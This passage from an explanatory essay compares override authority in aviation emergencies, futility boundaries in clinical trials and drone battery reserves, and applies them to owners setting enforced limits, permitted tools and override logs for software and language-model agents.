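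The second party also needs to be independent of whoever wants the mission to continue. In trials of new drugs, the company has a strong interest in good results. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the international body that harmonises drug-testing standards, therefore recommends giving the interim results to an independent committee. The committee's members should generally have no conflicts of interest and no role in running the trial.

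For software agents, part of this second check can be automatic. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run computer networks, and proposes tying each level of autonomy to a list of permitted tools, a budget and checks that the agent can't bypass. An agent might be allowed to draft a change to the network but not to apply it. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that make changes themselves, where a mistaken approval would matter most.

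US law lets a captain override flight rules in an emergency without asking anyone. eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3) makes the captain the final authority on operating the aircraft. If an emergency requires immediate action, paragraph (b) lets the captain deviate from any of the general flight rules, but only as far as the emergency requires. Paragraph (c) requires the captain to send a written report if the head of the FAA requests one. FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) adds that a captain who departs from an air traffic clearance must tell controllers as soon as possible. eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* gives remote drone pilots the same authority and the same duty to report.

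The problem with this arrangement is that the captain decides whether there is an emergency. A captain determined to land may see one where another wouldn't, or may cause one by flying on until no safe option is left. The law therefore limits what an emergency permits and allows a review afterwards. A crew without the fuel to go elsewhere may land in fog when landing would normally be forbidden, but the emergency doesn't excuse their earlier decision to fly past the last alternative airport. Removing the captain's authority to break rules in an emergency would be worse, because no set of rules covers every emergency, and a captain who had to obey every rule might have no lawful way to save the aircraft.

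This reply works less well for a software agent. The duty to report gives a captain a reason to be careful, because a bad explanation can end a career. A program doesn't have that incentive, so the duty has to influence its owner instead. The harness can record every override automatically rather than waiting for a request, but someone has to read those records and correct the rule. Until an agent has a good record, its owner can leave emergency authority with a remote pilot and allow the agent only specific, listed exceptions.

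### If people may ignore the threshold

Clinical trials show how an override can invalidate the calculation behind a threshold. Researchers may check the results partway through a trial and stop if the drug seems unlikely to prove effective. The result at which they stop is called a *futility boundary*. Stopping a trial of a drug that works is a false abort.

Freitag, Li and Rauch (2024), in *Optimal futility stopping boundaries for binary endpoints*, set the boundary without assigning a penalty to each mistake. They consider small trials in which every patient receives the drug and either responds or doesn't. They limit the chance of wrongly stopping to 5%, and the loss of *power*, the trial's chance of detecting a drug that works, to 5 percentage points. They also require the interim check to come between one third and two thirds of the way through the trial. Among the boundaries that meet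 these requirements, they choose the one that stops the most trials of ineffective drugs.

In one of their examples, a drug is ineffective if 25% of patients respond and worth pursuing if 40% do. The table compares their boundary with an older one from statistician Richard Simon's "optimal" design. The last two rows were calculated with the binomial formula.

| | Freitag and colleagues | Simon |
|---|---|---|
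| Patients before the check | 39 | 20 |
| Stop if the number who responded is at most | 10 | 5 |
| Patients if the trial continues to the end | 62 | 71 |
| Trials of an ineffective drug that stop | 62% | 62% |
| Trials of a useful drug that stop | 4.5% | 12.6% |

Both boundaries catch the same share of ineffective drugs, but the later check causes about a third as many false aborts. However, with the later check, 19 more patients receive an ineffective drug before the trial can stop.

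Researchers must stop a trial that crosses a *binding* futility boundary, but they may continue past a *non-binding* one. The difference affects how strict the final test must be to limit false positives, in which an ineffective drug passes by luck. Suppose the designers allow 50 false positives in every 1,000 trials of ineffective drugs, and a lenient final test would let 70 through. If a binding boundary would stop 20 of those 70 trials early, the designers can use the lenient test and stay within the limit. But if researchers ignore the boundary and continue those 20 trials, all 70 drugs pass and the limit is exceeded.

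Freitag and colleagues found that ignoring the boundary in Simon's optimal design raised the false-positive rate from a limit of 5% to as much as about 7%. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns in its guidance *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) that if a trial continues past a binding boundary, the agency will probably treat it as having failed to show that the drug works, whatever the final result. Even so, according to Freitag and colleagues, the FDA centre that oversees vaccines and other biological products has reported several cases in which researchers ignored boundaries that were supposed to be binding.

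The safer method is to set the final test as though nobody will stop the trial for futility. The false-positive limit then holds whether or not the researchers follow the futility boundary. ICH generally recommends such non-binding boundaries for this reason, and because the decision to stop may depend on safety or other results that the boundary doesn't include. *Evaluation of the protective efficacy of a spatial repellent to reduce malaria*, the protocol of a trial in Kenya, uses a non-binding boundary. The trial may stop halfway if a repellent with no effect would produce a result at least as good more than 34.5% of the time, but it may also continue without raising the false-positive rate.

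This protection means the designers can't use the lenient final test, so the trial may need more patients. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* points out that stopping for futility also makes the trial less likely to detect a useful drug. To avoid overstating the power, designers should calculate it as though the researchers always stop at the boundary. The power and false-positive calculations then each assume whichever behaviour gives the worse result.

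ICH also advises that a plan that allows researchers to depart from a rule should name in advance the factors that might justify a departure. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, recommends that researchers state who will make the final decision to stop. The owner of a drone or a language-model agent can require both the list of factors and the named decision-maker with very little effort.

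### Reserves behind an advisory threshold

The same reasoning applies to a fuel or battery reserve. Suppose the worst trip home uses 25% of a drone's charge, and the drone must land with at least 5%, so its software forces it to return at 30%. The owner then adds an advisory threshold at 40%, where the software recommends returning but the pilot may continue.

Most pilots obey the advice, and their drones come home with plenty of charge. The owner may conclude that the reserve is too large and lower the enforced return to 20%. This is the same mistake as relaxing the final test in a drug trial on the assumption that a futility boundary has already removed the worst cases. If 500 flights a year reach 40%, pilots continue to 20% on one in ten of them, and one trip home in 50 needs the full 25%, the owner will lose an average of one drone a year, although a calculation that assumed every pilot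 obeyed would predict no losses.

The owner should keep the enforced return at 30% and size the reserve as though every pilot will ignore the advisory threshold. That threshold is still useful because it reduces how often a drone gets close to its reserve. But the owner can't rely on it to protect the reserve, just as an airline can't rely on crews to go around whenever an approach is unstable. If pilots can also cancel the return at 30%, that limit is advisory too, and the reserve must be protected by a limit they can't cancel.

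Telling a language model to start writing its answer when 20% of its tokens remain does not reserve those tokens for the answer unless the harness also removes the search tools at that point.

When the owner estimates how many deliveries the advice will prevent, the cautious assumption is that every pilot turns back at 40%. If that would cause more false aborts than the business can tolerate, the advisory threshold is too high, even if pilots have so far hidden the problem by routinely ignoring the advice.
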